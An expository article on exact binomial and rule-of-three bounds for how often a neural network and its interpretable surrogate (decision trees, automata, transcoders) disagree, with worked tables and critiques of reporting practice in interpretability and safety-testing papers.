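# Finite-sample statistical bounds on disagreement between a neural network and its surrogate

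## Source networks, surrogates and the rate at which they disagree

A surrogate is a simpler model used in place of a more complicated one. Here the complicated model is a trained neural network f, called the source network, and the surrogate is written g. A modern network has millions or billions of numerical weights, and an engineer can learn very little by reading them about what the network will do with a given input. A surrogate has a form that people can follow, such as a tree of yes-or-no questions, so engineers study it and apply their conclusions to the network.

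Those conclusions hold only where f and g give the same output, and a surrogate rarely matches its source on every input. Anyone using a surrogate therefore needs to know how often the two differ. The usual method is to run both on a finite set of test inputs and count the differences. Inferring from this count how often they differ on other inputs is a statistical problem, and much of it has exact solutions.

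### Three kinds of surrogate

A decision tree applies a sequence of simple tests to an input, such as whether an applicant's income is above 30,000, to reach an answer. To distil a tree from a classifier, a network that sorts inputs into classes, an engineer runs the classifier on many inputs and fits the tree to the classes it assigns rather than the correct ones. The tree therefore copies the network's mistakes along with its successes. The tree and the classifier disagree on an input when they assign it different classes.

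Finite automata can serve as surrogates for networks that process sequences. An automaton reads a string one symbol at a time, moves between a fixed number of states, and accepts or rejects the string at the end. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, built automata from recurrent networks, which also read symbol by symbol but keep their memory in a vector of real numbers. They used L*, an older learning algorithm that needs answers to two kinds of question: whether the target accepts a particular string, and whether a proposed automaton is correct, with a counterexample if it is not.

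The procedure runs the network on a single string to find out whether the network accepts it. Nobody can check a proposed automaton on every string, so the procedure compares it with a coarse finite model of the network's internal states. Where these two differ, the procedure runs the network to see which is wrong and corrects that one. Weiss and colleagues point out that the automaton and the coarse model can become identical without the automaton matching the network, so testing remains necessary. Here a disagreement is a string that f accepts and g rejects, or the reverse.

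The surrogates that dominate current research stand in for parts of large language models. A language model takes a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, a word or piece of a word. Each of its layers has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a dense block that transforms each token's vector separately. The neurons inside an MLP are hard to read because a single neuron responds to many unrelated things. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, use the name "interpretable replacement network" for the sparse models that researchers train as readable stand-ins. They define the two common types. A transcoder takes the vector h that enters an MLP and approximates what comes out:

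TC(h) = W_dec φ(W_enc h + b_enc) + b_dec ≈ MLP(h)

The matrix W_enc expands h into a much longer list of features, the function φ sets most of them to zero, and W_dec builds the output from the few that remain. People can label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it. A sparse autoencoder has the same form but is trained to reconstruct h.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a variant called a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads from one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Replacing every MLP's outputs with the transcoder's produces a "replacement model" that makes its own next-token predictions. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, instead trained a separate language model with most of its weights fixed at zero, along with maps called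 bridges that translate between its internal vectors and those of an existing dense model. The idea of a surrogate is older than language models, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, connect today's circuit tracing to work in the 1990s that extracted automata from recurrent networks.

For a replacement model, the most common definition of a disagreement is a text after which f and g rank different tokens first.

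### The comparison rule

Trees and automata return a single answer, so there is little choice in how to compare them with their source networks. Language models return a probability for each token in a vocabulary of many thousands, and two such lists almost never match exactly, so measuring disagreement requires choosing which differences count.

*Measuring and Reducing Cross-Vendor Mismatch in Language Models* (2026) compares two executions of a language model rather than a model and its surrogate, but its comparison rules apply equally well to a surrogate. The four rules test agreement on the leading token, on the top five tokens in order, on the top five as an unordered set, and on the whole generated text up to 1,024 tokens. If lower-ranked tokens within the top five swap places while the leading token stays the same, the input counts as a disagreement under the ordered rule but an agreement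 under the leading-token rule. The whole-text rule is much stricter. If two models differ on the next token with probability 0.1% at each step, independently, the chance that all 1,024 tokens match is 0.999 to the power 1,024, about 36%, so a 0.1% disagreement rate per token becomes a 64% rate per text.

For continuous outputs, a disagreement rate also requires a tolerance, the size of error above which two outputs count as disagreeing. *DifFRACT* (2026) replaces all 32 MLPs of an image generator with transcoders and compares the outputs with the original's on 512 prompts by mean squared error. If outputs had to match exactly, the two models would probably disagree on every prompt, and the disagreement rate would not be useful.

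The measured disagreement also depends on how the surrogate is run. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) distinguishes three protocols for a model with replaced MLPs. In the first, each replacement receives the clean vectors that the original model computes. In the second, it receives vectors that already carry the errors of earlier replacements. In the third, only one MLP is replaced at a time. Replacements that copied each MLP's computation exactly would score about the same under all three, but imperfect ones may not, so an agreement figure means little unless the protocol is reported with it.

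Two reasonable measures can rank surrogates in opposite orders. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, compared transcoders with a cruder surrogate that keeps only the most active of the MLP's own neurons and passes the result through a small trained correction. The transcoders reconstructed the MLP's output vectors much more accurately, but the cruder surrogate came closer to the original model's next-token probabilities in KL divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. On this evidence, the cruder surrogate is the better choice for predicting the model's behaviour, despite its larger reconstruction error.

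All these rules depend only on outputs. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a toy model with a known internal structure, whose surrogate matches its behaviour but replaces a multi-step computation with a sum of single-step ones. The surrogate could have a disagreement rate of zero and still describe the mechanism incorrectly.

### Fidelity and accuracy

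Fidelity is the share of inputs on which the surrogate gives the same output as the source network. Accuracy is the share on which a model gives the correct answer. People easily confuse the two, partly because authors sometimes use one word for both. Weiss and colleagues label their results "accuracy", but they compared the automata with the networks, so the figures are fidelity. They range from 99.8% to 100% on 1,000 random strings at each of several lengths, and each is an average over three experiments.

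A surrogate can be as accurate as its source network and still disagree with it often. In an invented example, a source network answers 900 of 1,000 test questions correctly. Surrogate A also answers 900 correctly, but its 100 mistakes are on different questions, so it disagrees with the network on 200. Surrogate B gives the same answers as the network except on ten questions that the network got right, so it disagrees on ten, even though it answers 890 correctly.

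| | Source network f | Surrogate A | Surrogate B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 900 | 900 | 890 |
| Same answer as f | 1,000 | 800 | 990 |
| Disagreements with f | 0 | 200 (20%) | 10 (1%) |

A is as accurate as the network and B is slightly less accurate, but A disagrees with the network on one input in five.

Accuracy figures limit the disagreement rate, but only loosely. If f errs at rate e_f and g at rate e_g, the disagreement rate is at most e_f + e_g, because the two can disagree only where at least one of them errs. It is at least the difference between the two error rates, because a model that errs more often must err somewhere the other does not. When both error rates are 10%, the disagreement rate can be anywhere from 0 to 20%, and surrogate A's is 20%. Surrogate B has an error rate of 11% and a disagreement rate of 1%, the lowest possible for that error rate.

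In a real case of this kind, Weiss and colleagues trained a network to recognise simple email addresses, and it reached 100% accuracy on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. Their extraction procedure quickly found that the network accepts "25.net", which is not an email address. The correct rule for email addresses, used as a surrogate, would classify every string correctly but disagree with the network on "25.net". A faithful surrogate has to accept that string too. An auditor needs the faithful surrogate because the purpose of the audit is to find the network's errors.

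Some studies report both task loss and KL divergence. *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025) studies a language model adapted to identify cell types. It reports the task loss of the original model, of a version with every MLP replaced by a transcoder, and of a version with the MLPs removed, along with the KL divergence of each altered version from the original.

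### The true rate, the observed rate and the upper bound

Let D be the test distribution, the source from which the test inputs come. It might be uniformly random strings of length 50, or passages sampled from a large collection of web text. The disagreement rate is

p = P(f(x) ≠ g(x)) for x drawn from D,

where "≠" means "differ under the stated comparison rule". The value of p is a fixed number that nobody knows. It belongs to the pair f and g, to the rule and to D together, and a change in any of them changes it. Weiss and colleagues extracted automata from two networks trained to recognise balanced brackets, and the automata followed the nesting only to depth 8. They still agreed with their networks on 99.98% of the training strings, some of which nest to depth 11. On a test distribution made up only of the deepest strings, the same automata would presumably do far worse.

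To estimate p, a tester draws n inputs independently from D, runs f and g on each, and counts the k inputs on which they disagree. The observed rate k/n is the natural estimate of p, but it can be very misleading when n is small. If p is 1% and n is 100, the chance of seeing no disagreements, and so an observed rate of zero, is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

For this reason the useful figure is usually an upper bound: a number U, computed from k and n, that p is unlikely to exceed. The bound is one-sided because the user worries about more disagreement than the test showed, and seldom about less. The confidence parameter δ sets how unlikely a failure must be. A procedure for computing U has confidence 1 − δ if, whatever the true p may be,

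P(p ≤ U) ≥ 1 − δ,

where the probability runs over the random draw of the test set. With δ = 0.05 the confidence is 95%. After n tests with no disagreement, for example, the 95% bound is about 3/n.

"95% confident" describes the procedure that produces the bound. If a thousand laboratories each drew their own test set from D and computed a bound, on average at most 50 would get one below the true rate p. A laboratory with one test set cannot tell whether its own bound is too low. The phrase also doesn't mean that p has a 95% probability of lying below the particular bound computed. Since p is fixed, that statement would need a prior distribution over p, and the procedure uses none.

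The guarantee requires that the inputs be independent draws from D and that f and g both be fixed before the draw. Real tests often fail to meet these conditions.

### Published agreement figures for replacement models

The best-known figure comes from Ameisen and colleagues, who trained cross-layer transcoders on an 18-layer language model. With their largest transcoder, which had 10 million features, the replacement model's top-ranked next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. Agreement rose with transcoder size and was higher than with ordinary transcoders trained one layer at a time. They report neither an uncertainty interval nor a prompt count with the 50% figure. Elsewhere in the paper, they use a set of 260 prompts to evaluate attribution graphs, which are diagrams of the features that led to an output on one prompt. If the 50% also came from 260 prompts, the 95% upper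 bound on the disagreement rate would be about 55%, and sampling error would be too small to explain the gap between surrogate and source.

The choice of prompts matters more for interpreting the figure. Ameisen and colleagues took short passages from the Pile, an open collection of text, and kept only tokens that the model predicts correctly with less than 80% confidence, to drop the "boring" ones. D is therefore a filtered distribution, and agreement may well be higher on ordinary text, where many tokens are easy. Fidelity and accuracy are also the same on the filtered tokens, because the source is always right and the surrogate agrees with it exactly when the surrogate is right too. The 50% therefore does not show whether the replacement model reproduces the original's mistakes.

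Ameisen and colleagues also build a "local" replacement model for a single prompt, which adds the surrogate's errors back in as constants and freezes the attention patterns. Its outputs on that prompt match the original model's exactly because of how it is built, so the match is not evidence of a low disagreement rate on other prompts.

Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* reports a follow-up result on the open model GPT-2 Small. Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained a cross-layer transcoder on 100 million tokens of web text and reports a "token accuracy" of 59%, which it describes as consistent with the results of Ameisen and colleagues. That comparison suggests that token accuracy measures how often the two models' top tokens match, though the phrase could also mean a match with the true next token. Here too, the paper gives neither the number of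 test tokens nor an interval.

Later work on cross-layer transcoders often reports a "replacement score" instead, which measures how much of an attribution graph runs through the transcoder's features rather than its reconstruction errors. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open software library, reports a score of about 0.8 on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang et al., 2026) reports higher scores for its own training method than for rival methods on Qwen3-8B. A score of 0.8 does not mean that the two models choose the same token on 80% of inputs, and it gives no value of k from which to compute a bound.

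Intervals do appear elsewhere in this literature. *Planning or Improvisation* (2026) tests where in a prompt an intervention on open cross-layer transcoders has its strongest effect, and finds the same position on all four prompts in each of two set-ups. The paper reports a 95% Clopper-Pearson interval of 0.40 to 1 for each result, so four successes out of four are compatible with a true rate as low as 40%.

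## The exact binomial bound and the rule of three

Counting disagreements is like counting heads in a series of coin flips, where the chance of heads is the disagreement rate p. Statisticians derived an exact bound on p for this problem in the 1930s. The bound depends only on the number of disagreements k, the number of tests n and the confidence parameter δ, and it holds for any pair of models and any value of p.

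### From a count to a bound

Suppose that a tester fixes f, g and the comparison rule, and then draws n inputs independently from D. Each input produces a disagreement with probability p, whatever happened on the others. A particular sequence of results with j disagreements and n − j agreements has probability p^j (1 − p)^(n−j), and C(n, j) different sequences have that many disagreements. Adding up the cases from 0 to k gives the probability that the total number of disagreements, K, is at most k:

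P(K ≤ k) = Σ C(n, j) p^j (1 − p)^(n−j), summed over j = 0, 1, …, k.

This probability falls steadily as p rises, because a pair of models that disagrees often is unlikely to produce a low count. The exact binomial bound discards every value of p that would make a count as low as the observed one too improbable:

U(k) = the largest p for which P(K ≤ k) ≥ δ.

Suppose a test finds 2 disagreements in 1,000 inputs and δ = 0.05. If the true disagreement rate p were 0.5%, the chance of seeing 2 or fewer would be about 12%, which is above δ, so the bound does not exclude 0.5%. If p were 1%, the chance would be about 0.3%, so the bound excludes 1%. The chance is 5% at p ≈ 0.628%, which is the 95% upper bound.

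The guarantee follows from the definition of U(k), which falls below the true p only when the count k is so low that P(K ≤ k), computed at the true p, is less than δ. These counts form the lower tail of the distribution, so the probability of observing one of them is also less than δ.

No formula that uses only the count and gives higher bounds for higher counts can give a lower value than U(k) at any k and still hold with probability at least 1 − δ. If one did, then for a true p between its value and U(k), it would be wrong whenever the count was k or lower, which happens with probability more than δ. This is why Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, calls the bound "essentially, perfectly tight".

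The actual chance of error is often below δ, because counts are whole numbers. With n = 1,000 and a true rate of 0.4%, the 95% bound is wrong only if the test finds no disagreements, which happens 1.8% of the time. If the true rate is 0.2%, the bound is never wrong. As *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) explains, some regulators require exact intervals because their coverage cannot fall below the stated level. Exact intervals are somewhat wider than necessary for many values of p.

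The argument fails if the surrogate was fitted to the test inputs, because the surrogate then disagrees with the network on those inputs with probability below p, and the number of disagreements is therefore not binomial with parameter p.

### The clean test

For a clean test, where k = 0, the sum has a single term, (1 − p)^n, the probability that all n inputs produce agreement. Setting it equal to δ and solving for p gives

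U(0) = 1 − δ^(1/n).

The inequality (1 − p)^n ≤ e^(−pn), which is nearly an equality when p is small, gives a simpler form of the bound. Setting the right-hand side equal to δ gives p = ln(1/δ)/n. At 95% confidence, ln(1/0.05) ≈ 2.996, and rounding up gives the rule of three, 3/n. At 99% confidence, the numerator is about 4.6. The simpler form is always slightly larger than the exact bound, so it is conservative.

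| Clean tests n | Exact 95% bound | 3/n | Exact 99% bound | 4.6/n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% | 4.50% | 4.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.299% | 0.3% | 0.459% | 0.46% |
| 10,000 | 0.02995% | 0.03% | 0.0460% | 0.046% |

By n = 100 the approximation is close enough for practical use. It is less accurate for very small tests: at n = 10 the exact 95% bound is 25.9% and the rule gives 30%. Browne, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems Comments and Replies*, proposed 3/(n + 1.7) instead and found it to be within about 1% of the exact value from n = 3 upwards. But his formula usually falls slightly below the exact bound, so a tester who wants the full 95% confidence should use 3/n or compute the exact value.

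Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9999% changes the numerator of ln(1/δ)/n from 3.0 to 13.8, so a tester can cut the risk of a wrong bound from one in twenty to one in a million with fewer than five times as many tests. Certifying a disagreement rate ten times lower at the same confidence takes ten times as many tests, which makes very small rates hard to certify.

When one of Weiss and colleagues' automata matched its network on all 1,000 random strings of a given length, the two could still disagree on up to 0.3% of strings of that length (the 95% upper bound).

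Some published tables give a higher figure for the same test. Bland's *Detecting a single event* lists an upper limit of 0.37% for 1,000 cases without an event, following the rule 3.7/n, because it uses a two-sided interval that allows a 2.5% chance of error at the upper end. *Planning or Improvisation* also uses a two-sided interval, reporting 0.40 to 1 for four successes out of four. A one-sided 95% bound on the same data would give a lower limit of 0.47. Both conventions are sound, but results are comparable only if they use the same one.

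### Tests that find disagreements

When k is above zero, the bound has no simple formula. It equals the 1 − δ quantile of the beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k, which any statistics package and common spreadsheet programs can compute. The table compares this bound for 1,000 tests with the one from the textbook normal formula, k/n + 1.645 √((k/n)(1 − k/n)/n), which treats the observed rate as if it followed a bell curve.

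| Disagreements k in 1,000 tests | Observed rate | Exact 95% bound | Normal formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.299% | 0% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.474% | 0.264% |
| 2 | 0.2% | 0.628% | 0.432% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 1.05% | 0.867% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.69% | 1.52% |

The exact column gives similar rules of thumb to the rule of three when there are disagreements. With n tests, the bound is about 4.7/n for one disagreement, 6.3/n for two, 10.5/n for five and 17/n for ten. A single disagreement in 1,000 tests therefore gives a bound more than 50% higher than zero disagreements would. The ratio of the bound to the observed rate falls from nearly five at k = 1 to 1.7 at k = 10.

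The normal formula fails at k = 0. It estimates the spread from the data, and a test with no disagreements has no spread, so the formula returns a zero-width interval at zero, however many inputs were tested. At k = 1 the interval has some width, but its upper limit is still below the exact bound for k = 0. If the true rate is 0.3%, a test of 1,000 inputs finds zero or one disagreement about 20% of the time, and in all these cases the normal "95%" bound is below the true rate.

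Langford found the same fault in ordinary machine-learning practice. He trained decision trees on a collection of standard datasets, tested them on held-out examples, and compared the exact interval with the usual one, which extends two standard deviations on either side of the observed error rate. Some of the usual intervals included impossible error rates, below 0 or above 1. When a tree made no test errors, the usual interval had zero width. The normal formula is worst at the low disagreement rates that good surrogates have.

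Another common shortcut, the Hoeffding bound, is valid but loose. Its formula is k/n + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)), which gives 3.9% for a test of 1,000 inputs with no disagreements, about thirteen times the exact bound. It is loose because it allows for as much random variation as a disagreement rate of 0.5 would produce, and rates near zero produce much less. The gap is smaller at moderate rates. Langford gives the example of 38 errors in 100, where the Hoeffding interval is 0.26 to 0.50 and the exact interval is 0.30 to 0.47.

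The exact bound can also be used to plan a test. To certify a disagreement rate below 1% at 95% confidence, a tester needs 299 inputs with no disagreements, 473 with at most one, or 628 with at most two. A good surrogate is more likely to pass the larger tests. If its true rate is 0.1%, it passes the first test 74% of the time, the second 92% and the third 97%. The tester must choose among the three before looking at the results, because extending a failed test until it passes gives a bad surrogate more than one chance to be certified.

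### From medical statistics to machine learning

Clopper and Pearson introduced the interval in *The use of confidence or fiducial limits* (1934), which included charts for finding the limits for a given sample or planning the size of a new one. The special case of no events attracted attention much later. Louis published a short note on it in 1981, and Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained it to doctors in their 1983 article "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" Their examples included a surgeon with a perfect record and an airline that had never had a fatal accident.

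Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, retell the best-known example from that article. Radiologists had long used a contrast agent that caused a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. A new agent had been given to 167 patients with no such reaction. By the rule of three, the upper bound on its risk is 3/167, or 1.8%, which is twelve times the known risk of the old agent. If the new agent were as dangerous as the old one, there would still be a 78% chance of seeing no reactions in 167 patients, so their absence is almost no evidence that the new agent is safer.

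*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) restated the rule of three for an audience of surgeons, some of whom were claiming zero mortality for new keyhole operations. It recommended the rule for series of more than 30 patients.

Winkler and colleagues also show that the bound can mislead when used as an estimate. A screening test for rare metabolic disorders in newborns had given about 13,000 correct negatives and no false positives when Smith's daughter became the first child to test positive. If the false-positive rate is set to the rule-of-three bound of 0.023%, and the disorder affects one child in 250,000, the chance that she had it is 1.8%. Their own calculation, which combined the test record with expert judgement, gave 5.3%. Using the upper bound, which seems cautious, makes the disorder look about a third as likely. Similarly,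 an engineer who treats a disagreement between f and g as a sign of tampering would underestimate the chance of tampering by using the upper bound on p as the rate of false alarms.

Langford applied the exact bound to a classifier's error rate, under the name "test set bound". He describes it as a game in which a learner commits to a classifier without seeing the test examples, and a verifier then draws the examples, counts the errors and computes the bound. The same procedure suits an audit in which one party supplies a surrogate and another decides whether to rely on it.

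The bound on errors becomes a bound on disagreements when the tester replaces the correct answer with the source network's output. In *Bound to Disagree*, Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026) run two models on inputs that neither model saw in training, count the inputs on which the top-ranked classes differ, and apply the exact bound to that count. The procedure needs no correct answers, so it can use unlabelled inputs, which are much cheaper to collect.

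In one experiment, Bazinet and colleagues compared language models with quantised copies, whose weights are stored in fewer bits to save memory. The models, DistilBERT and GPT-2, classify Amazon reviews as positive or negative. For the best 4-bit copies, the 99% bound on disagreement was about 2%. The researchers set aside 85% of their training data to count disagreements, which by their figures is well over two million reviews. With so many tests, the bound is almost equal to the observed rate, so the 2% reflects real differences between the models and more testing would hardly reduce it.

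### Tokens from the same document

Langford calls independence of the examples the "only unverifiable assumption" in his framework. He gives the example of a classifier that predicts rain. Consecutive days often have similar weather, so a hundred consecutive days contain less information than a hundred days spread over several years. Nearby passages of text are often similar too, so a test of a language model's surrogate can easily overstate n.

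Suppose a tester draws 1,000 documents of 500 tokens each, compares the top-ranked next token of f and g at every position, and finds no disagreement. Treating each token as a separate trial gives n = 500,000 and a 95% bound of 0.0006%. But a surrogate's errors tend to cluster in certain documents. If it has no feature for legal citations, it may make many errors in a court judgment and none in a recipe. The test had only 1,000 chances to include a document that causes such errors, however many tokens each document held.

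Survey statisticians face this problem when they interview several people from each household, and they correct for it with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Here m is the number of tokens per document, and ρ is the correlation between disagreement on two different tokens of the same document. Dividing the total number of tokens by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent tokens that would estimate p equally well. With m = 500 and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 50.9, so 500,000 tokens have an effective sample size of about 9,800.

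| Correlation ρ | Design effect | Effective tokens | 95% bound for a clean test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 500,000 | 0.0006% |
| 0.01 | 6.0 | 83,500 | 0.0036% |
| 0.1 | 50.9 | 9,800 | 0.031% |
| 0.5 | 250.5 | 2,000 | 0.15% |
| 1 | 500 | 1,000 | 0.3% |

Even a correlation of 0.01, too small to notice in most data, makes the bound six times larger.

The formula corrects the variance of an estimated rate, but the bound from a clean test depends on the probability of seeing no disagreements, so applying the formula here is only an approximation. A simple model shows that the approximation can be good. Suppose a share q of documents is troublesome, each token in those documents produces a disagreement with probability 10%, and no disagreements occur elsewhere. The correlation ρ is then about 0.1. A troublesome document of 500 tokens would almost certainly contain at least one disagreement,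 so a clean test bounds q at 0.3%. The token rate is a tenth of q, so its bound is 0.03%, matching the table.

The tester doesn't know ρ and can't estimate it from a clean test, because estimating a correlation requires variation in the data and every result is the same. The tester could borrow a value from an earlier surrogate or a different network, but the bound would then depend on an assumption that the tester can't check with this test and that can change the bound by a factor of up to 500.

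The safe approach is to treat each document as one test and record a disagreement if f and g differ anywhere in it. The documents are independent draws, so the exact bound applies without any assumption about disagreements within a document. In the example, this gives an upper bound of 0.3% on the fraction of documents of this kind that contain any disagreement. If the documents are equally long, 0.3% is also an upper bound on the token rate, because the documents with disagreements make up the same fraction of tokens as of documents.

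Counting documents works less well once disagreements appear. If disagreements were independent and occurred on 0.1% of tokens, about 39% of 500-token documents would contain at least one, and the document count would give only a very loose bound on the token rate. The tester can instead check one randomly chosen position in each document, which gives 1,000 independent tests of the token rate but discards most of the data. If many documents contain disagreements, the tester can also estimate ρ from the results and use the design effect with some confidence.

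To compute a bound from a published token accuracy, such as Goodfire's 59% on GPT-2 Small, a reader would therefore need the number of test documents as well as the number of tokens. Copies and templates cause the same problem. A test set of 400 prompts made from ten templates by changing the names may give little more information than ten independent tests, and web text contains many repeated passages.

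### Random outputs and repeated prompts

Language models usually choose each token at random from their predicted probabilities. The temperature setting controls how random the choice is, and at temperature 0 the model always takes the top-ranked token. When the outputs are random, p becomes the probability that f and g differ if the tester draws one prompt and runs each model once. If the tester draws a new prompt for every test, the results are still independent and the binomial bound is still exact.

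When answers are sampled, however, a disagreement doesn't necessarily mean that the surrogate is wrong. Suppose that the source network answers a question "yes" 90% of the time and "no" 10% of the time, and that the surrogate has exactly the same probabilities. Independent runs of the two networks will give different answers 18% of the time, as often as two runs of the source network would. A tester can avoid this problem by comparing top-ranked tokens or the probabilities themselves, or can run the source network twice on each prompt and report how often its two answers differ as a baseline.

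Running the same prompt many times raises the problem of correlated tests again. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, argues that safety tests should repeat prompts more, because a single answer can miss failures that occur only some of the time. His main test uses about 225 prompts on four models, with 100 answers per prompt at temperature 0, 50 at 0.5 and 20 at 0.8. He treats each answer as a separate trial whose probability of failure is fixed for a given model, prompt and temperature.

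This is a sound way to study one prompt. A hundred clean answers to it bound its failure rate at about 3%, but they are no evidence about any other prompt. If all 22,500 answers that one model gave at temperature 0 were clean, applying the rule of three to the answers would give a bound of 0.013%, but the test would contain only 225 different prompts. If those prompts were independent draws from D, the safe bound would be 3/225, or 1.3%. Broadwater chose five prompts from each category of a risk taxonomy, so even that bound would apply to an equal mix of those categories, and it would describe actual use only if users sent the same mix.

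Broadwater's preliminary experiment found failures in about 5.5% of answers at temperature 0, 6.8% at 0.7 and 7.6% at 1.0. He takes the 5.5% as evidence that unsafe behaviour varies from run to run even at temperature 0. The average over prompts cannot establish that, because a model that always failed on 5.5% of the prompts and never on the rest would produce the same number. In that case the correlation between answers to the same prompt is 1, and the other 99 answers add no information to the first.

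A tester who wants to bound p with a fixed number of runs should therefore use as many different prompts as possible. With 10,000 runs of each model and no disagreements observed, testing 10,000 prompts once each gives a bound of 0.03%, while testing 100 prompts 100 times each guarantees a bound of only 3%. Repetition is useful when the tester wants to know about particular prompts, such as whether a surrogate that matched the network once on an important case will do so reliably.

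### Reporting k and n

A report of "0% disagreement" gives no useful upper bound on p unless it includes the number of tests. A clean test of 10 inputs is compatible with a true rate of 26%, while a clean test of 10,000 limits it to 0.03%. Medical researchers often left the interval out when they had seen no adverse events, according to *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997), partly because the usual approximate formulas cannot produce one. The omission matters most in those cases, because the reader sees an observed rate of zero and cannot tell how far above zero the true rate might be.

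Rounding a percentage can also hide disagreements. Four disagreements in 1,000 tests are 99.6% agreement, which a table without decimals would show as 100%. The 95% upper bound on the disagreement rate is then 0.91%, about three times the bound for 1,000 tests with no disagreements. Reporting the number of disagreements and the number of tests avoids this problem and lets readers compute the bound at any confidence level.

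A usable report might read, "no disagreement on the top-ranked next token in 3,000 independently drawn documents, one position per document; one-sided 95% upper bound 0.1%". This gives the comparison rule, both counts, the independently drawn unit and the kind of bound. The report should also name the source of the documents and include any earlier test sets that the tester discarded. If the true disagreement rate is 1%, a test of 299 inputs has a 5% chance of showing no disagreement, and a tester who draws 20 such sets has a 64% chance of getting at least one with no disagreement. Publishing only that set would make the surrogate look better than it is.

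## Why n tests cannot certify a disagreement rate far below 1/n

A clean test of 10,000 inputs gives a 95% upper bound of 0.03%, or 3/n, on the disagreement rate. Someone who plans to use the surrogate on millions of inputs may need a much lower figure, and might hope to get one from a cleverer analysis of the same 10,000 results. The chance of a clean test, (1 − p)^n, shows why this hope fails. When p is small, this chance depends almost entirely on np, the number of disagreements the tester should expect to see. For n = 10,000 the chance takes these values:

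| True disagreement rate p | Expected disagreements np | Chance of a clean test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 0.005% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 37% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 99% |
| 0 | 0 | 100% |

After 10,000 tests with no disagreements, the tester can be confident that the true rate is not 1 in 1,000. But a surrogate with a rate of 1 in 100,000 would usually pass all 10,000 tests too, as a perfect one would. If the tester thought the perfect and imperfect surrogates equally likely beforehand, this result would lower the probability of the imperfect one only from 50% to 47.5%.

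### A limit on every possible rule

Suppose a tester follows some rule for deciding, from the results of n tests, whether to certify that the disagreement rate p is at most ε. The rule may use any calculation and may include random choices. The only condition is that if p is above ε, the tester certifies the bound with probability at most δ.

Let c be the probability that the tester certifies after a clean test. A surrogate with a rate p slightly above ε produces a clean test with probability (1 − p)^n, so the tester wrongly certifies it with probability at least c(1 − p)^n. The condition says that this cannot exceed δ. Because that holds for every p above ε, however close,

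c ≤ δ/(1 − ε)^n.

A perfect surrogate always produces a clean test, so the tester certifies it with probability c. The highest probability with which any valid rule can certify a perfect surrogate is therefore the right-hand side, which is about δe^(nε) for small ε.

With 10,000 tests and a tolerance of 1 in 100,000, nε is 0.1, and at δ = 0.05 the best chance is about 5.5%. A tester who ignored the results and certified one surrogate in twenty at random would also satisfy the condition, and would certify a perfect surrogate 5% of the time. The 10,000 tests add half a percentage point. The best chance rises quickly as the tolerance approaches 3/n:

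| Tolerance ε, with n = 10,000 | nε | Best chance of certifying a perfect surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 5.05% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | 5.5% |
| 1 in 20,000 | 0.5 | 8.2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 14% |
| 1 in 5,000 | 2 | 37% |
| 3 in 10,000 | 3 | 100% |

The best chance of certifying a perfect surrogate reaches 100% at nε = ln(1/δ), where the exact binomial bound begins to certify every run of n tests with no disagreements. At smaller nε, the tester could achieve the best chance only by randomly choosing which of these runs to certify. Accepting less confidence helps little, because even a certificate that may be wrong half the time cannot give a bound below about 0.69/n if a perfect surrogate must always receive it.

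Setting ε to zero gives c ≤ δ for every n, so no number of tests can certify that a surrogate is perfect. Chang (2026) makes the same point in *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models*. A long run without an event can support the claim that p is at most some positive ε, but never that p is exactly zero.

### Choosing inputs and stopping early

The proof above uses only the record of agreements and disagreements. A real tester also sees the inputs and outputs and can choose which inputs to try, but this doesn't help in general. Suppose we copy f and change its answers on randomly chosen inputs that make up a fraction slightly larger than ε. If D covers so many inputs that repeats are negligible, the copy's disagreement rate is almost exactly that fraction. The chance that n different inputs all miss the changed ones is about (1 − ε)^n. When they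 do, the tester sees exactly what a perfect surrogate would have produced, so it is just as likely to certify the copy. The same limit on c follows. Choosing each input based on earlier results doesn't help either, because the changed inputs are random.

Real surrogates tend to have patterns in their errors, and a tester who knows those patterns can do better by using them. *Token Complexity of Certifying Stochastic-Oracle Reliability* (2026) proves a lower bound on the number of queries needed to certify a system with random outputs, even if the tester chooses each query after seeing all earlier answers. The proof assumes a limit on how much any single query can reveal about which of two hypotheses is true. If one known input would expose a bad surrogate immediately, that assumption fails and a single test may be enough.

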